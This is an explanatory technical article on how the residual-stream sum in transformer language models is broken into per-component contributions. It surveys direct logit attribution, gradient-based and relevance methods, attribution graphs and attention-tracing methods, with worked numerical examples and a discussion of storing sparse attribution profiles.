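# Sparse attribution profiles and trajectories in transformer language models

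## What a transformer adds up to predict a token

A transformer language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. To choose each token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Apart from one rescaling, that score is a sum with a term for each part of the network. An attribution profile lists those terms for a single token of a response, and a sparse profile keeps only the few largest. A trajectory tracks the terms from one token of the response to the next. Researchers can use these records to investigate which parts of a model produced a token, whether the same computation occurs in other responses, and whether the model's internal computation differs between faulty and correct answers.

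The practice has no settled name. Most of its tools come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. The idea of a trajectory is older than transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points to Elman, who in 1991 tracked the internal state of a small recurrent network as it processed a sentence word by word. According to the survey, most current methods for finding the computation responsible for an output explain one specific token, and behaviour that unfolds over many generated tokens remains hard to isolate and summarise.

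### Tokens, positions and the running sum

The prompt is the text that a user or developer supplies, and the response is the text the model generates after it. The two form one sequence inside the model, and a token's position is its place in that sequence. The model uses its state at position $t$ to score the candidates for position $t+1$. The target positions are the positions whose predictions one wants to explain. For a 40-token prompt and a 200-token response, they run from 40 to 239, because the first token of the response is predicted from the state at position 40.

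At each position the model starts from an embedding, a vector of numbers that it looks up for the token. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer holds several attention heads and one multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which some papers call a feed-forward network. Every head and every MLP computes a new vector of the same length and adds it to what is already there. The running sum is the residual stream, and the habit of analysing transformers through it goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). After the last layer, the residual stream at position $t$ is

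$$x_t = e_t + \sum_{\ell,h} a_t^{\ell,h} + \sum_{\ell} m_t^{\ell},$$

where $e_t$ is the embedding, $a_t^{\ell,h}$ the output of head $h$ in layer $\ell$, and $m_t^{\ell}$ the output of that layer's MLP. One of the models that Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, take apart is Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 36 layers of 32 heads. For that model the sum has 1,189 terms at every position: 1,152 heads, 36 MLPs and the embedding.

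The simplest case is a model with no MLPs. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) uses such a model, whose residual stream is the sum of the token embedding, a position embedding and the head outputs. In any transformer with more than one layer, though, each term depends nonlinearly on earlier terms. The sum shows exactly what each component added, but not why the component added it.

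Some newer designs change the sum. Hyper-connections replace the single residual stream with several parallel streams that the model mixes from layer to layer, and Attention Residuals uses attention to select among the outputs of earlier layers. *GHC* (2026) describes both and widens the connections between the parallel streams and the layers. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not carry over directly. The equation above describes the standard architecture, so anyone tracing a model with one of these newer designs has to rederive it.

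### From the sum to a probability

Two steps turn the final residual stream into scores. The first is a normalisation. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models*, explain, the older form, LayerNorm, subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. Models such as Llama 2 use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries. The second step multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. With RMSNorm, the logit (raw score) of a candidate token $v$ is

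$$z_v = \frac{w_v \cdot x_t}{\rho}, \qquad \rho = \mathrm{rms}(x_t),$$

where $w_v$ is the unembedding vector for $v$ with the learned scale folded in. Since $x_t$ is a sum, $w_v \cdot x_t$ is a sum too, and each component gets its own term. The divisor $\rho$ depends on the whole stream, and to treat the terms as separate one has to hold it fixed at the value it took in that pass.

The softmax function then converts logits into probabilities:

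$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about seven times as probable. Many researchers therefore break down the difference between two candidate tokens' logits rather than a single logit.

Gao and Gao did this for a task in which the model must choose between two made-up labels, and used the split to check their measurements. The terms they recorded, added up and divided by $\rho$, matched the model's actual logit difference with a mean error of 0.045 nats in Qwen3-4B and 0.048 in SmolLM3-3B (a nat is one unit of natural-log probability). The formula is an identity, so the error is presumably due to rounding. It is still large enough to keep in mind, because on their longer prompts the average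 logit difference in Qwen was only 0.68 nats, and no single head contributed more than 0.2.

### What moves between positions and what stays

Attention is the only place where one position's state can draw on another's. At position $t$, a head compares a query vector computed from the current state with a key vector computed from each position up to and including $t$. A softmax over those comparisons gives weights $\alpha_{t,s}$ that add up to one, and the head's output is

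$$a_t = \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{t,s}\, x_s W_V W_O,$$

where $x_s$ is the residual stream that the head receives at source position $s$, after normalisation, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are learned matrices. The restriction $s \le t$ is the causal mask, which stops a position from using tokens that come after it. An MLP, by contrast, applies the same function at every position independently, as *DePass* (2025) sets out in its account of the architecture.

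A head's term therefore splits into one piece for each source position. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this split to compare how much the developer's instructions and the user's conflicting request each add to the first token of a response. An MLP's term doesn't split as readily by source position, but it can still depend on earlier tokens, because attention in lower layers may already have brought their information into the MLP's input.

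Qwen3-4B solves Gao and Gao's task in two steps, both of which require attention to move information between positions. The prompts list sentences, each followed by an arbitrary label (complaints get "bar", compliments get "foo"), and end with an unlabelled sentence. First, about twenty heads in the middle layers copy the class of each sentence into the residual stream at its label. Then, at the end of the prompt, about ninety heads in the upper layers match the new sentence's class against the stored ones and copy over the label that fits.

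### Replaying a stored response

Because of the causal mask, the state at position $t$ depends only on the tokens up to $t$, so in principle it is the same whether or not the later tokens exist yet. A researcher who has kept the text of a response can therefore run the prompt and response through the model as one sequence and get the logits and internal states for every position in a single forward pass. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) use this in *DiFR* to check whether a company that serves a model has run it as advertised. They note that processing a known sequence often has three to five times the throughput of generating it.

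The replay computes the same function, but its results rarely match to the last bit. Floating-point addition gives slightly different results when the order of the operands changes, and serving software changes that order with the load and input length. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) generated responses with Llama-3.1-8B, replayed them, and compared the full logit vectors. With the serving engine vLLM in its default mode, 53 of 384 pairs matched bit for bit. All 384 matched in vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but that mode left mismatches on Gemma3-4B. Only the engine that Qin and colleagues had built for the purpose produced exact matches in every case.

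Two runs that don't match bit for bit may still differ very little. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens were identical when a second implementation repeated the choice with the same random seed. Generating the response afresh can cause much larger differences, because one changed token becomes part of the context for every later token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that even when a model always takes its top-scoring token, changing the hardware or batch size under the 16-bit format BF16 can alter the length of a response by up to 9,000 tokens. Storing and replaying the original tokens avoids this problem, since every position then has the same text before it.

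### Activation, contribution and causal effect

Three quantities tend to run together in discussions of what a component "did".

An activation, such as the output of a neuron inside an MLP or the attention weight that a head gives to an earlier token, measures how strongly a part of the model responds. A contribution is the signed share of a chosen output score that a stated rule assigns to that part. A single neuron's contribution to the logit for token $v$ is its activation multiplied by the dot product of $w_v$ and the vector that the neuron adds to the stream. A neuron with an activation of 5 therefore contributes zero to that logit if its vector is at right angles to $w_v$. Similarly, a large attention weight on a tiny vector contributes very little, as Ferrando and colleagues note.

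A part's causal effect is the change in the output when someone alters the part and reruns the model, and it can be larger than the part's contribution. When Gao and Gao switched their prompts so that the other label became correct, the upper-layer heads that fetch the label accounted directly for about a quarter of the swing in the logit difference. On another set of prompts, they copied the outputs of twenty of those heads from the switched prompt into the original one, which moved the answer by 1.08 nats out of a possible 1.80 (60%). These results are compatible because the sum assigns each contribution to the component that wrote it last, and much of what these heads fetch reaches the logits only after later heads and MLPs have processed it. When Gao and Gao froze the inputs of the last six layers, so that only the direct route remained, the effect fell to 0.39 nats.

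A component can also make a large contribution when its causal role in the task is doubtful. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) traced GPT-2 small on sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", where the answer is the name that occurs once. Components in the first layer scored highly, but they scored just as highly on control sentences in which no name repeats. The components that earlier experiments had tied to the task mostly lost their scores on the control sentences. Chen and colleagues liken the first-layer components to a bias term, a constant that is present whatever the prompt.

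### Depth and position

The residual stream is indexed by position and layer. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) writes the state at position $t$ after layer $\ell$ as $h_t^{\ell}$. These states form a grid, with positions along the bottom and layers up the side. A column shows how one prediction forms from layer to layer. In Gao and Gao's figures for Qwen, for instance, attention in layers 21–29 added 0.14 nats to the logit difference at the end of the prompt, attention in layers 30–35 added 0.66, and the late MLPs subtracted 0.11. A row shows one component at successive positions in the text. A sequence up a column is called a depth trajectory, and the architecture sets its length, while a sequence along a row has one step per response token.

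Information on this grid can't move directly from a higher layer to a lower one. A head in layer 31 reads earlier positions as they stood after layer 30, so later positions can use what layer 30 adds only in the layers above it. Information returns to the bottom only through the token the model picks, which becomes the next position's embedding. A long response therefore takes a separate pass up the layers for each token, and these passes are linked by attention and by the text itself.

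### Learned features

Heads and MLPs are coarse units, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Barez and colleagues survey the usual remedy, the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that takes the activations $h$ at one place in the model, encodes them as a much longer list $z$ in which nearly every entry is zero, and rebuilds $h$ from that list. In its standard form, training minimises $\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$, where $\hat h$ is the rebuilt vector and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to penalise nonzero entries. Another version keeps only the $k$ largest entries, with $k$ commonly between 32 and 150. Each entry of $z$ has its own direction in the model's activation space, and the entry and its direction together form a learned feature. A transcoder works similarly but takes an MLP's input and learns to produce the MLP's output, so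 its features stand in for the MLP's computation. A cross-layer transcoder does this for the MLPs of several later layers at once. In each case the rebuilt vector is a weighted sum of directions plus a constant offset, so learned features can replace an MLP's single term in the sum for $x_t$, with one extra term for the reconstruction error.

### Traces, profiles and trajectories

A 500-token response has 594,500 contributions, 1,189 for each token. A compact trace keeps a smaller record for each token, for example the ten largest contributions and the names of their components, or 5,000 labeled numbers for the whole response. An attribution profile is the list of contributions at one target position. At the token "Paris", a head in layer 24 might contribute +0.9, the MLP in layer 30 +0.4, and the embedding −0.1. A trajectory is a sequence of such values over successive positions, such as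 +0.1, +0.9 and +0.2 for the same head at three tokens in a row.

Few papers use these terms in exactly this way. Zeng and colleagues use "direct logit attribution", and Chen and colleagues use "credit", for the quantity that Gao and Gao call a direct contribution. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* uses a head's "contribution" to mean the whole vector that the head adds, before any comparison with a token. Karvonen and colleagues call the compressed activations they store fingerprints. The meaning of "trajectory" varies the most. Elman used it for a path of hidden states, and Barez and colleagues also use it for the generated text itself.

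## Scoring what each part contributes to a token

The sum for $x_t$ gives every component its own vector, and several rules can turn those vectors into scores. The rules differ mainly in what they hold fixed. Direct logit attribution fixes only the final normalisation and scores each component by its direct contribution to the output. Other rules trace a component's influence through later heads and MLPs, which requires freezing or approximating more of the network.

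### Direct logit attribution

With RMSNorm, the logit of token $v$ is $w_v \cdot x_t / \rho$. Putting the sum for $x_t$ into this expression gives

$$z_v = \sum_c \frac{w_v \cdot c_t}{\rho},$$

where $c_t$ is the vector that component $c$ adds at position $t$. Each term is that component's direct contribution. A researcher runs the model once, records $\rho$ and every $c_t$, and takes one dot product per component. For the older LayerNorm, one also subtracts from each component's vector its own mean and divides by the standard deviation of the whole stream. Chen and colleagues use the value of the divisor from that particular forward pass, because an average over many prompts would mix their different scales.

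Take a one-layer model whose residual stream has only two entries. The embedding is (1, 0), head 1 adds (3, 1), head 2 adds (−1, 1), and the MLP adds (4, −1). The stream is then (7, 1), and its root mean square is $\sqrt{(49+1)/2} = 5$. If the candidate token's output vector is (2, −1), the contributions are

- embedding: (2·1 − 1·0)/5 = 0.4
- head 1: (2·3 − 1·1)/5 = 1.0
- head 2: (2·(−1) − 1·1)/5 = −0.6
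- MLP: (2·4 − 1·(−1))/5 = 1.8

They total 2.6, which is the logit: (2·7 − 1·1)/5.

The contributions add up exactly to the logit because they all have the same divisor, $\rho$. But $\rho$ depends on all the components, so a component's contribution differs from the amount by which the logit would fall without it. Deleting the MLP's vector leaves a stream of (3, 2) with a root mean square of about 2.55, and the logit becomes 4/2.55, or about 1.57. The logit falls by 1.03, although the MLP's contribution was 1.8, because the smaller divisor enlarges the remaining terms. Freezing the divisor is a convention for dividing up the logit the model produced, and it doesn't predict the logit with a component removed.

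One also has to choose the output vector. Chen and colleagues subtract the average unembedding vector from $w_v$, or use the difference between two tokens' vectors to explain why the model ranked one answer above another.

### Which earlier tokens a head drew on

The piece of a head's contribution that belongs to source position $s$ is

$$\frac{\alpha_{t,s}\; w_v \cdot (x_s W_V W_O)}{\rho}.$$

Suppose head 1 in the example gives weight 0.75 to one earlier token, whose transformed vector is (4, 0), and 0.25 to another, whose vector is (0, 4). Multiplying each vector by its weight gives the pieces (3, 0) and (0, 1), which contribute 1.2 and −0.2 to the logit. The second token therefore lowers the logit, which we couldn't tell from the attention weights alone.

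Zeng and colleagues add up these pieces separately over the tokens of the developer's instruction and those of the user's conflicting request. Their formula omits normalisation. Omitting the divisor doesn't change which sum is larger, since both sums share it, but omitting RMSNorm's learned scale could, because that scale reweights individual entries of the stream. In heads where the user's sum exceeds the developer's by a set margin, they scale up the stored value vectors (the $x_s W_V$ in the formula) at the developer's tokens and scale them down at the user's. On the simplest prompts, this edit raised the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B followed the developer's instruction from 6.8% to 83.5%. The scores can therefore guide an effective edit, but this result alone doesn't show how much the choice of heads mattered, as strengthening the developer's tokens in other heads might also have helped.

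A source position also differs from a source token, because the head reads the stream at $s$ after the lower layers may have moved information there from other positions. In Gao and Gao's label task, the middle layers copy each sentence's class to the position of its label. When a later head reads from the label position, its contribution is attributed to that position even though the information came from the sentence.

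### Contributions that pass through later components

Suppose the MLP in the example has one active neuron, and ignore the normalisation before the MLP. The neuron reads the second entry of the stream and adds (2, −0.5) multiplied by that entry. The embedding and the two heads sum to (3, 2), so the neuron's activation is 2 and its output is (4, −1), as before. Each head supplied half of that activation, so if the MLP's contribution of 1.8 is reassigned to the components that caused it, each head gets 0.9.

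| Component | Direct | Through the MLP | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Head 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Head 2 | −0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| MLP | 1.8 | passed back | n/a |

Head 2 appears to lower the token's logit if we count only what it writes directly to the output, but to raise it slightly if we also count its effect on the MLP. Removing the head and rerunning the MLP with the divisor still at 5 lowers the logit to 2.3, which agrees with the head's total of 0.3. If we also recompute the divisor, the divisor falls to about 4.26 and the logit rises to 2.70. A smaller divisor increases the magnitude of every token's logit, so this higher logit does not necessarily mean a higher probability.

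The same thing happens in real models. The standard test case is indirect object identification, in which the model must work out that Bob gave a drink to Alice. In 2023, Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads for this task in GPT-2 small. Some of these heads, the name movers, copy a name to the output. Duplicate-token heads detect the repeated name, and S-inhibition heads use that information to make the name movers attend less to it. Only the name movers need to write the answer's direction into the stream, so a head can have a direct score close to zero even when the answer depends on it. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason direct scores become less informative in early layers.

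Activation patching measures a component's full effect by overwriting its output, usually with its output on another prompt, and rerunning the model. Each component needs its own forward pass, so patching all 1,189 components of Qwen3-4B separately at each token of a 200-token response would take 237,800 passes. The methods below use less compute and are meant to trace indirect routes from the activations of a single run.

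### Tracing back with the attention weights fixed

An early attempt at this starts from the final stream and asks how close each incoming vector lies to the sum it helped to form. For a sum $y = z_1 + \dots + z_m$, Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, define

$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max(\lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y \rVert_1,\; 0),$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. A vector's importance is its share of the total proximity. The search keeps every vector whose importance exceeds a threshold, moves to the stream states from which those vectors came, and repeats the step there. In the example, attention leaves (3, 2), whose length by this measure is 5. The embedding lies at distance 4 from it, head 1 at distance 1 and head 2 at distance 5. Their importances are 0.2, 0.8 and 0, so head 2 drops out of the graph, even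 though the neuron owes half its activation to it.

This rule needs one forward pass and no backward pass. Ferrando and Voita processed 50 examples of the name task in 5 seconds, against a reported 8 minutes for ACDC, an automated search based on patching. The scores can't be negative, and they don't depend on which candidate token is being considered, because they compare vectors with the stream rather than with any token's output direction. In GPT-2 small, most of the heads in the routes belonged to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found, but several heads outside that circuit appeared on nearly every prompt. These heads no longer appeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for sentences with three different names. The raw scores therefore reflect general processing as well as work specific to the task, much like the first-layer scores that Chen and colleagues compare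 to a bias term.

Gradient-based scores keep the sign of each contribution and measure it for a specific target token. Fixing all the attention weights, all the normalisation divisors and each MLP neuron's ratio of output to input leaves only multiplication by constants and addition in the network. A component's whole influence on the logit is then the dot product of its output with a single vector. At the point where the heads write in the example, that vector is the sum of a direct part, (2, −1)/5 = (0.4, −0.2), and a part that goes through the neuron, (0, 0.9), which gives (0.4, 0.7). Its dot products with the embedding and the two heads' outputs are 0.4, 1.9 and 0.3, the totals in the table. A backward pass computes this vector for every layer and position at once, so each output score needs one forward and one backward pass, however many components the model has. A 200-token response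 has 200 output scores and therefore needs 200 backward passes.

Holding the ratio of output to input fixed gives a different score from the ordinary gradient. Many models use an activation function called SiLU, which turns an input of 2 into about 1.76. Its slope at that point is about 1.09, so multiplying slope by input gives 2.18, which over-credits whatever supplied the input. The ratio of output to input is 0.88, and multiplying it by 2 gives 1.76, the neuron's actual output. Layer-wise relevance propagation is a family of attribution methods that pass an output score backward using local rules like this one. Among methods for circuit discovery, the search for the components responsible for a behaviour, Jantsch and colleagues list RelP (relevance patching, 2025) as the one based on relevance propagation. In their tests on Llama-3.1-8B, the plain gradient ranked input tokens worse than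 a random ordering did on two of three datasets.

### Graphs over learned features

The method behind attribution graphs uses a similar frozen backward pass but stops it at learned features, so the result shows the intermediate steps as well as the end-to-end scores. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, begin by training a cross-layer transcoder to stand in for a model's MLPs. Their largest one for an 18-layer test model had 10 million features. With all the MLPs swapped out, the altered model's top token matched the original's on 50% of a set of test prompts. (They had chosen prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident.)

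A stand-in that disagrees with the model half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected version for each prompt. They add back the transcoder's reconstruction error at every layer and position, and fix the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their observed values. The corrected version exactly reproduces the model's activations and logits on that prompt.

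The nodes of the graph are the active features, the prompt's token embeddings, the reconstruction errors and the output logits. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \; d_s^{\top} J\, e_t,$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s$ the direction it writes, and $e_t$ the direction that the target reads. The matrix $J$ describes how a change in the stream at the source reaches the target through residual connections and fixed attention alone. For a feature that writes to several layers, one adds up the expression over those layers. If a source has an activation of 4 and each unit of it adds 0.5 to the target's input, the edge is 2. A target's incoming edges add up to its input before the activation function, and they can have either sign. An influence that passes through another MLP layer shows up as a path of several edges.

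One backward product starting from $e_t$ gives all the edges into $t$, so a full graph needs one product for every target node instead of one for the whole prompt. With about a hundred active features per token, even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues keep only the edges that most influence the output. The transcoder also has to be trained, but the same one can then be used for every prompt to that model.

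The exact match on one prompt doesn't guarantee that the features interact as the model's own neurons do. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by pushing the model's activations along a feature's direction and checking whether other features and the output changed as the graph predicted. They report that the results were, qualitatively, generally consistent with the predictions, with some deviations.

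Ameisen and colleagues give the model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completes with "DAG". The graph contains a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features that promote the word's first letter, to a feature that promotes "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the graph. They suspect that it matters mainly by changing where heads attend. If so, the graph could not show that effect, because the method holds the attention weights constant.

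All the methods so far (direct attribution split by source position, information flow routes, gradients with fixed attention, and attribution graphs) measure what a head moved, given where it attended, but do not explain why it attended there. For the name task, they leave out the step in which the S-inhibition heads redirect the name movers' attention.

### Sending credit through gates, queries and keys

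One remedy is to split the credit between whatever made the model select a piece of information and whatever supplied it. The same issue arises inside MLPs. In the common SwiGLU design, a neuron's activation is the product of two values computed from the residual stream, one of which acts as a gate on the other. If the gate is 2 and the other value is 3, the product is 6. There is no obvious reason to credit all of it to either factor, and crediting 6 to each would count the product twice.

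Layer-wise Target Propagation, called Dual Path Attribution in an earlier version of the paper, starts with the token's unembedding vector and passes it down through the layers, much like the frozen gradient. At each MLP, half the weight goes through the gate and half through the reading it multiplies. At each attention head, half goes through the values, a quarter through the queries and a quarter through the keys. The query and key routes pass through the softmax, which Jantsch and colleagues replace with a first-order approximation. A component's score is the dot product of its output with the vector that arrives at its layer and position. Scores can be positive or negative, and one forward and one backward pass are enough to score every component.

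The equal split is an empirical choice. On prompts that ask for a well-known fact, input tokens were ranked best when 50–70% of the weight went through the content routes (values and ungated readings), while heads and neurons were ranked best at about 20%. Jantsch and colleagues use 50% throughout as a compromise, so a lower share might work better for someone interested only in heads and neurons. The softmax approximation also loses some of the score at every layer, so the scores at the input don't add up to the logit. Jantsch and colleagues report a normalised error of 0.73 in that total, compared with 1.01 for the ordinary gradient multiplied by the input.

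Jantsch and colleagues' main test zeroes out either the highest-ranked inputs or components or everything else, and records the probability of the right answer. A more direct check compares the scores with activation patching for all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 prompts of the name task. The correlation was 0.80, and the two methods agreed on 14 of the top 20 heads. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, which they attribute to about 900 heads with negligible effects, whose order is mostly noise. That explanation is plausible, and it means the order of the small scores is not very informative. On a reading-comprehension dataset, the method took 129 seconds, compared with 5,371 for patching.

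Unpack, Chen and colleagues' method, reaches the selecting components by a recursion instead of a gradient. It proceeds as follows.

1. Compute every component's direct contribution to the chosen logit.
2. Divide a head's contribution among the source positions, according to how much each one's weighted value added.
3. Divide each of those shares into thirds. One third goes to the components that wrote the source position's key, one to those that wrote the query, and one to those that wrote the value, in proportion to what each supplied.
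4. Divide an MLP's contribution among its neurons, and each neuron's share among the components that drove its activation.
5. Repeat for every component that received credit, until all of it has reached the token embeddings.

In the two-entry example, step 4 splits the MLP's 1.8 equally between the two heads, as the gradient did. The recursion also records the computation path, for example from the embedding of the second "Bob" through the first MLP to an S-inhibition head's value input.

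Dividing credit in proportion to signed amounts causes trouble when the amounts nearly cancel. If two components supply +10 and −9, the sum is 1, and their shares are 10 and −9 times the credit that came in. A few such steps in a row produce scores far larger than the logit they are meant to explain. Chen and colleagues therefore never let the divisor fall below 0.8 times the sum of the absolute amounts, here 15.2. The shares become 0.66 and −0.59. This keeps the scores stable, but the shares now add to 0.07, so about 93% of the credit disappears at that step. Some floor seems necessary. Without one, Unpack ranked the correct name above the second mention of the other name on only half of ten prompts, and any multiplier from 0.2 upward raised that to all ten.

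The recursion needs a single forward pass and no gradients, but it compares every component with every later one, so the work grows with the square of the number of layers. Chen and colleagues ran it on models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and expect that models beyond 10 billion may need further shortcuts.

Their main test is again the name task in GPT-2 small. In the best variant, the correct name received the most credit of any token on 97 of 100 prompts. In variants that followed only the keys, it did so on at most 21, so the query and value routes carry much of the relevant information. Chen and colleagues also traced the score of the wrong answer ("Bob"). Its first mention got about 22% of the positive credit and its second mention 7%. In matched sentences without a repeated name, a name in that second position got about 24% of the credit for predicting itself. The second "Bob" triggers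 the suppression of the name, and its low credit fits that role.

Chen and colleagues also started the recursion at individual heads. Among the components that shaped the name movers' queries, an S-inhibition head typically ranked first, which matches the known circuit. But they knew in advance to look at the queries. Ranking components by their total credit over all routes moves MLPs and early heads toward the top merely because so many paths run through them, and the researchers don't yet have a general way to correct for this. They also tested Unpack only on the name task, so it is unclear how well it works when nobody knows the circuit beforehand.

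### Why a head looks where it does

Dual Path Attribution and Unpack assign a fixed share of the credit to queries and keys. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains the attention score itself. Before the softmax, a head's score for a pair of positions is $x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k$, where $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the residual streams at the query and key positions and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. The paper writes each stream as a sum of learned features, a bias and an error. Multiplying out the product gives one signed term for every pair of a query-side and a key-side item, and the terms add up exactly to the score. A hundred active features on each side make 10,000 feature pairs, which the researchers sort by size.

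Kamath and colleagues also divide each edge of an attribution graph among the heads that carry it, to find out which heads are worth explaining. This is hard in transcoder graphs, because an edge can jump many layers and the number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the distance. They instead train sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer. Several heads in that layer may still share an edge, but no chain of heads across layers can carry it. However, attributions through the MLPs are then no longer linear and may hold only close to the prompt being studied.

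Kamath and colleagues tried this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The original attribution graph had a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output, which shows only that the model copied the name. The new terms indicate that the responsible heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the feature for such names from the key side of these heads, the model stopped copying and predicted generic aunt names. They had to edit roughly 3–10% of all heads to get this result. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, editing fewer than half as many was enough, which suggests that other heads normally compensate.

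A multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War gave a similar result. The heads that retrieved the letter "B" attended to that option because features for "correct answer" were active on its tokens. In steering experiments, the researchers weakened those features on B and added them to another option, and the results supported this explanation.

These terms explain a score before the softmax, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of the other positions. With two positions, a score of 3 gives an attention weight of 0.95 if the other score is 0, and 0.05 if it is 6. A full explanation would therefore also cover why the head did not attend to other positions. The terms for those positions are available, but Kamath and colleagues still have to search through them by hand.

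*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduces ACC++, which works with the attention weight after the softmax and needs no trained features. It handles one head and one pair of positions at a time.

1. Pick a head and a pair of positions to which it gives substantial attention.
2. Write the stream at the query position as a sum of the outputs of earlier components.
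3. Split each output along the head's own reading directions, which come from a singular value decomposition of $W_{QK}$. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
4. Rank the candidates by integrated gradients, which average the gradient of the attention weight along a path between a baseline and the actual input. Remove them from the top, recomputing the weight each time, until it falls below a threshold.

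The key side works the same way. A head in the last layer of GPT-2 small, with 144 earlier components and 64 directions, has about 9,200 candidates. A component that adds 2 to the score of every position leaves the attention weights unchanged. ACC++ works after the softmax, so it gives that component no credit, whereas a breakdown of a single score before the softmax would show it as a large term.

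Franco and colleagues trace a whole answer by starting from components with a direct effect on the logit, finding the signals that explain each one's attention, and repeating this for the components that produced those signals. This takes one forward pass. On the name task in Gemma-2 2B, the graphs had 215 edges on average, compared with 7,086 for the method's predecessor, which ranked candidates by a linear approximation to attention. In an automated test, short plain-language descriptions fitted 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

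Some of the descriptions explain why a head attended to a particular token. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", a name mover in GPT-2 small attends to "Kelly". Four earlier heads had written a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair" at that token, and another head had written a matching signal at the final "to". When the two names appear in the other order, the same name mover relies on more general cues about repeated structure.

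The signals are causal for attention in the limited sense that the procedure selects them so that the head would attend elsewhere without them. This doesn't establish how much the final answer depends on them. Franco and colleagues removed subsets of the signals in the name task and report that this often, though not always, changed the model's performance. When an MLP wrote the signal that drew a head's attention, ACC++ can identify the MLP, but not which earlier components caused it to write the signal.

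## Keeping only the largest contributions at each position

A sparse profile keeps only the entries of an attribution profile that are largest in absolute value, because a component that lowers a score by 1 matters as much as one that raises it by 1. It stores these entries as a short list of pairs, each giving a component's index and its signed contribution. In the example from the last section, the embedding contributed 0.4 to the logit, head 1 contributed 1.0, head 2 contributed −0.6 and the MLP contributed 1.8. A sparse profile of length two would be (MLP, 1.8) and (head 1, 1.0).

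Shorter lists take less storage and are easier to read and compare. How much they leave out depends on the rule for choosing entries and on how concentrated the model's computation was.

### Storage

A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads, 32 MLPs and one embedding, or 1,057 components at each position. A 1,000-token response therefore yields about 1.06 million scores, which take up 2.1 MB at two bytes each. Keeping 20 index-value pairs per token, with two bytes for the index and two for the value, takes 80 kB. The saving hardly matters for one response, but for 100,000 responses it reduces storage from 211 GB to 8 GB.

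Keeping only the largest entries reduces storage much more if we split heads by source position, because a head at position $t$ then has $t$ pieces instead of one. Even without a prompt, a 1,000-token response has 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 pairs of target and source positions. With 1,024 heads, this gives about 512 million scores, or 1 GB. Twenty entries per token still take only about 100 kB, with the index now three bytes long. The dense record grows with the square of the length. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) counts 5,022,103 connections for a 100-token input to a model of this shape, roughly a hundredth of the 512 million scores for 1,000 tokens.

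Finding the largest entries normally means computing all of them, although one can discard the rest before moving on to the next position. Even that is hard on very long inputs, since one head's attention weights over 100,000 tokens fill 20 GB. *Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García et al., 2025) avoids storing them all. Its algorithm divides the earlier tokens into branches, discards the branches that match the current tokens less well, subdivides the rest, and repeats until $k$ small blocks remain.

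### Three cutoff rules

Top $k$ keeps the $k$ contributions with the largest absolute values. A threshold keeps every contribution above a chosen size. A share rule adds contributions from the largest down until they make up a set share of the total absolute contribution, such as 90%.

Suppose two tokens both have a logit of 10. At token A, one component contributes 9 and ten others contribute 0.1 each. At token B, 200 components contribute 0.05 each.

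| Rule | Entries kept at A | Sum kept at A | Entries kept at B | Sum kept at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 10 | 9.9 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Above 0.2 | 1 | 9.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% share | 1 | 9.0 | 180 | 9.0 |

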